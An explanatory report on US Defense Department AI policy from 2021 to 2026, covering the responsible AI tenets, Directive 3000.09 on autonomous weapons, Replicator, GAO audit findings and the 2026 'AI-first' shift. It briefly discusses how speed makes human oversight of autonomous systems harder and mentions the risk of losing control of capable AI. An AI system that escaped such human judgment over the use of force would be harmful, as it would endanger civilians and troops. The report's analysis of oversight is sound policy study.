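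Critics also argued that faster machine decisions would make it harder for people to monitor and overrule a system. This is a serious problem for Austin's position because he valued AI for its speed but relied on people to catch its mistakes. An officer can correct a bad forecast of fuel demand the next day, but a missile-defense system that picks the wrong target may fire before anyone notices, and disabling it afterward only prevents further mistakes. Most of the protection for fast systems therefore has to come from testing before they enter service.

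Austin admitted that there were "pressures" and "tensions", and that legal and ethical reviews of new technology could take time. But he rejected the idea that the department had to sacrifice results for responsibility, or the reverse. He may have been right over the long run, since commanders are unlikely to use a system they do not trust. In any single program, though, the equipment is still delayed by the time the review takes.

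Austin's promises were about individual military systems that fail to do what their operators want, and did not cover the wider risks that some researchers see in advanced AI, such as people losing control of systems more capable than themselves.

### The 2022 defense strategy

On 27 October 2022 the department released the National Defense Strategy, the Nuclear Posture Review and the Missile Defense Review. This was the first time it had published them together, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Releases National Defense Strategy, Missile Defense, Nuclear Posture Reviews*. In the foreword he signed, Austin wrote about getting technology more quickly but did not mention AI.

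AI has a small place in the Department of Defense's *2022 National Defense Strategy* (2022). The most important passage sorts technologies by who should pay to develop them. The department would fund research on directed energy, hypersonic weapons, sensing and cyber capabilities, and would "seed" opportunities in fields such as biotechnology and quantum science. In "trusted artificial intelligence and autonomy", it would be a "fast-follower" wherever commercial demand was already driving progress, adapting what companies had built.

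This was a more modest aim than the one Austin had set out in July 2021, when he said the department was determined "to develop and dominate the products and technologies of the future". It was also more realistic, because private companies were spending heavily on AI and employed many of the leading researchers. A month later, in November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT. But a military that follows industry depends on products designed for other customers, and it has less influence over how companies build and test them.

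Other passages dealt with AI more briefly. The department planned to develop autonomous systems, among other weapons, over the medium to long term to stop an enemy from seizing territory quickly. It also planned to recruit AI specialists aggressively and to bring its data, software and AI work together, which it had begun to do that year by folding the JAIC into the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). In a section on escalation, it warned that new uses of AI and other technologies could change combat and disrupt everyday supply operations in the United States. It did not restate the five ethical principles, and it described the kind of AI it wanted only as "trusted".

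In December 2023, Austin and his Australian and British counterparts announced that, as part of AUKUS, their countries would use shared AI algorithms on P-8A patrol aircraft to process the sonar data that crews collect when searching for submarines.

### A human in the loop for nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Posture Review contained the firmest limit on automation that the department published under Austin's signature. It committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

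The word "informing" extends the commitment beyond who gives the order. Before a president decides, officers have to judge whether an attack is really happening, and the review requires people to stay involved at that stage too. Analysts could still use AI to interpret satellite or radar data, and the passage does not define which actions are "critical" or how closely a person must check the software's output. An officer with two minutes to confirm a computer's warning is in the loop, but may have little choice except to trust it.

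The department partly addressed this problem of time in the same passage, stating that US forces could survive a first strike and did not rely on launching while enemy missiles were still in the air. It expected the president to have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. If that is correct, the United States has less reason to automate its nuclear decisions.

The commitment closely matched the NSCAI's advice of March 2021. The NSCAI had also wanted the United States to seek similar promises from Russia and China. In November 2024, Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the review nor the agreement included a way to verify compliance.

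### Remarks on drones and procurement, October 2025

After leaving office, Austin returned to the subject of speed at an investor conference held by the financial firm Raymond James in October 2025, where he talked mainly about drones and arms production. According to Washington Technology's *Defense industry must embrace speed and innovation, Austin says*, he said Ukrainian forces could now modify a drone within 15 to 20 days when the Russians found a defense against it, a pace he said had been "unthinkable" at the start of the war.

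Austin argued that a small country no longer needed a large air force, because it could gain air superiority by putting up enough drones and replacing them quickly. This went further than the evidence from Ukraine, where drones and ground-based missiles had together kept Russia from controlling the sky but had not given Ukraine control of it. His point about cost was stronger. He described an Air Force program in which one pilot directs several uncrewed aircraft flying alongside F-16s and F-35s, and said that losing many of the drones would not matter because they were cheap to make.

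He contrasted this with American industry, which took two years to make some weapons and munitions and could not keep up with a long war against a major power. He recommended more automated factories, joint production with allies, and more support for small and mid-sized companies. This advice was closely related to his business at Clarion Strategies.

Austin also criticized the procurement system as too slow. "It doesn't serve us well," he said. He had told senators in written answers in January 2021 that new capabilities were reaching the forces too slowly to meet the department's challenges.

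## How Kathleen Hicks led the department's AI policy, and what became of it

### Why AI fell to the deputy secretary

Kathleen Hicks joined the Department of Defense as a civil servant in 1993 and spent much of the next two decades there, working on strategy and planning. She later ran the international security program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. In February 2021 she became the first woman the Senate had confirmed as Deputy Secretary of Defense. She stood in for Austin during his hospital stay in January 2024 and served until January 2025.

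Most of the obstacles to using AI in the department were managerial. Software that predicts engine failures, for example, needs maintenance records that several services keep in different databases and formats. It also needs contracts, testers, trained users, and money from a budget that officials start drafting about two years ahead. No single service controls all of these, but the deputy secretary runs the budget process and can order the services to cooperate. In early May 2021, before she issued anything on AI ethics, Hicks told the services to share their data with one another by default.

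### The memo of May 2021 and the plan of June 2022

On 26 May 2021 Hicks signed a three-page memo on responsible AI, published by the Department of Defense (2021). It set six "tenets" for putting the five ethical principles into practice:

- Governance: the department and each of its branches need clear oversight and accountability for AI.
- Warfighter trust: troops need training, and systems need testing that includes real-time monitoring and measures of how confident an algorithm is in its output.
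- Product and acquisition lifecycle: officials must manage risk from the time they buy a system until they retire it.
- Requirements validation: responsible AI belongs in the documents that define what a new system has to do.
- Ecosystem: the department should work with universities, companies and allies on shared norms.
- Workforce: it must recruit, train and keep people who understand responsible AI.

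The JAIC was to coordinate the work through a new Responsible AI Working Council. Each major office had 14 days to name a colonel or a civilian of equal rank as its representative. The council had to give Hicks a draft plan within 90 days and a final one within 150, by late October 2021. It finished the final plan, the Department of Defense's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, in June 2022, about eight months late.

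Meanwhile, Hicks had reorganized the offices involved. Her memo of 8 December 2021 merged the JAIC, the chief data officer, the Defense Digital Service and an analytics office into the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which began work by 1 February 2022, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2024). Its head reported directly to her. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, Hicks later said she had wanted an "empowered" office. Its power came partly from hers, because an office without command over the services needs the deputy's support when one of them refuses to hand over data or change a program.

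The 2022 plan contained 64 "lines of effort", or tasks, each assigned to an office. Its main argument was that troops hesitate to use AI they do not trust, so better testing and clearer rules would speed up adoption. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor of federal agencies, the CDAO wrote the guidance, while the services and agencies carried out most of the tasks and found the people and money themselves. A service with other priorities could therefore easily put the work off.

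### Directive 3000.09

Hicks's most important decision on weapons was to approve a new version of Directive 3000.09 on 25 January 2023, replacing one from November 2012. The directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), separates two kinds of weapon by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets on its own once activated. A semi-autonomous one may find, track and rank possible targets and steer itself toward them, but it attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected.

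Both kinds must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment in advance, by deciding which weapon to launch, where it may search and for how long, so a person does not have to approve every shot. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term because no fixed level of judgment suits every situation. For example, a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, while officers planning to bomb a building may have days.

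The directive is more specific about design. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for instructions. Its controls must show what it is doing and how to turn its functions on and off. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The directive allows some failures, since it defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission.

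Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The directive exempts four groups of weapons:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to select their own targets.
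- Operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or mass attacks. They may only select objects, such as missiles, and an operator must be able to stop them.
- Operator-supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects.
- Systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, for example by jamming a drone's radio.

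Any official who conducts the reviews can ask the deputy secretary to waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need". A waiver leaves in place the rule on human judgment and the general duty to test, but the directive sets no time limit on waivers and does not require the department to disclose them.

### An imagined weapon in the review

Suppose the Army wants small attack drones that search a ten-kilometer square for truck-mounted air-defense radars and dive into any they find. It expects the enemy to jam radio signals, so no one will be able to direct the drones after launch.

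The Army's program office would first have to decide who selects the targets. An operator chooses the square and the type of radar, but under the directive a type of target is not a "specific target group", so the drones are autonomous. None of the exemptions applies, because the drones attack with explosives and have no supervisor.

Before formal development, the three officials would ask whether the design and plans keep the drones inside the square and stop them when their time runs out, and how the design protects objects that are not targets, such as a civilian weather radar. They would also need a preliminary legal review and a testing plan strict enough for the damage a mistake could cause. A working group of policy, legal, testing and AI staff would advise them.

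If the officials approved, engineers would build and test the drones, and the Army would return for the second review. The officials would then look for realistic test data, trained operators, a completed legal review, and a way to notice when conditions in the field no longer matched those in the tests. The Army would also have to show that it could quickly reprogram the drones if they acted in unintended ways. If it later wanted them to hunt fuel trucks instead, the change would probably require both reviews again.

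The Army could avoid all this by keeping a video link and having an operator pick each radar on a screen. The same drone would then count as semi-autonomous, as long as the Army did not intend to use it any other way. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the real example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, although Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. The directive forbids commanders from switching such a weapon to autonomous use without approval, but that is a weaker safeguard than using a drone that cannot select its own targets.

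The line between the two categories can also move during a mission. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one.

### Criticism and defense of the directive

Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic criticized the new version soon after its release. They wanted national laws that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. They pointed out that the directive covers only the Department of Defense, so it does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has flown armed drones, or the police and border agencies. They also urged the department to open its reviews to the public and limit waivers.

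The department had more modest aims for the update. According to the Department of Defense, Hicks said it would help the United States stay at the cutting edge of safety as well as of new weapons, and another official called it "a clarification, not a major change". Officials considered the 2012 text sound but wanted to make clearer which weapons needed the senior review. They also added the AI ethical principles and the working group.

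Human Rights Watch was right about the gap in coverage, but Hicks had no authority over other agencies, so only the president or Congress could close it. The department could have met the group's request for openness. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked over several months how the new reviews were going, the department would not say which weapons had been through them. Some details of a weapon have to stay secret, but the department could publish the number of reviews, refusals and waivers. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the process has ever stopped a weapon.

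### Replicator and the 2023 adoption strategy

On 28 August 2023 Hicks announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. China had more ships, missiles and troops near Taiwan than the United States could easily match, and she wanted to offset them with drones that commanders would be willing to lose. Replicator did not change Directive 3000.09, but the large number of drones made it harder to have an operator for each one. In *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) thought the program could lead to earlier decisions about how much to let weapons decide, and expected immense problems with technology, staffing and procurement.

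Hicks used her control of the budget to find about $500 million for the first year, mostly by moving money that Congress had already approved for other purposes. The first purchases included uncrewed boats and the Switchblade 600, a small flying munition that circles before it strikes. In September 2024 Austin added a second phase to protect bases from small drones.

The 24 months ended in August 2025. The department published no full count, but press reports that autumn put deliveries in the hundreds, so Replicator missed its main target by a wide margin. Some systems proved unreliable or too expensive to buy in large numbers, and the services struggled to find software that could control drones from different manufacturers together. The leadership that took over after Hicks left office was partly responsible for the failure, since it ran the program for the last seven months, but Hicks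 had chosen the deadline and most of the systems.

The department is still trying to solve the same problem. On 30 September 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. The command is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026) and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

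In November 2023 Hicks released a strategy for adopting data, analytics and AI across the department, which replaced separate strategies for AI and for data. According to the Department of the Air Force, it was meant to help leaders and troops make fast, well-informed decisions. It focused heavily on the quality of the department's data, because an AI system trained on incomplete or mislabeled records will repeat their errors. The CDAO issued instructions in March 2024 that included a yearly check on whether the strategy needed updating, as GAO had recommended.

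### What the auditors found

In November 2024, while Hicks was still in office, the DoD Office of Inspector General reported that the CDAO was overdue with both its plan and its policy for AI. The CDAO had by then existed for more than two and a half years.

GAO's report of 14 October 2026 found that 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 responsible AI plan were incomplete as of April 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. The working council that Hicks had set up did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that the division had been busy with other work, such as guidance on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

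The department had completed more than half of the tasks, but that count includes simple steps, such as naming a responsible AI lead in each part of the department, and does not measure whether the systems became safer. GAO came closer to measuring this by surveying officials in charge of ten AI projects, including systems that identify targets. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the six tenets. However, NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that four officials said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. These projects are a small sample of the 378 AI uses the department had counted by February 2026, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

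Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that the tenets came from a memo and did not have the force of a department instruction. Using a memo let Hicks act within four months of taking office, but it was also a weakness, because its effect depended on the deputy secretary continuing to ask for results. The council's meetings stopped around the time of the 2024 election, so the decline began before her successors took over. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to clarify the council's duties and address the staff shortage, but had carried out neither by 22 October 2026.

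### The change of policy in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the department made the CDAO report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. Some analysts warned that this could bury its work. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, argued that the office could now move faster because the department had put its innovation offices under one leader, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). The office kept its name, which its website still used in July 2026 and GAO used in October.

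Hegseth changed the policy itself in January 2026. He issued three memos on 9 January and spoke at the rocket company SpaceX on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The AI strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), a name the department now also uses, called for an "AI-first" force. It redefined responsible AI around models that give objective answers and have no company restrictions on lawful military use.

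In the speech, Hegseth rejected "equitable AI", which he associated with diversity programs and social ideology. He argued that such ideas confused the military's use of AI and that models tuned to them could not be relied on for the truth. He also said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully behave as its users intend.

The argument about ideology does not apply to the "equitable" principle, which dated from Trump's first term and did not mention diversity. A recognition system that often mistakes one group of civilians for fighters is inaccurate as well as unfair, so commanders have a military reason to fix it. Hegseth's argument about speed is more serious, because Americans could die if an enemy had better AI. But Hicks's policy also aimed to speed up adoption, and it relied on testing to give troops confidence in the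 systems.

In February 2026, the objection to company rules led to a dispute between the department and Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, over issues including Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons.

Directive 3000.09 was the next part of Hicks's work to come under review. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update it within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One aim, according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, warned that a hasty rewrite could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the department would protect them if it shortened testing or weakened human judgment.

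The 90 days ended in early September. No new version had come to light by early December 2026, so Hicks's text, including its reference to "equitable" AI, appears to still be in force. A Senate panel has approved a bill that would write the directive's review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the bill would also specify what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the weapon would have to record how it selected its targets.
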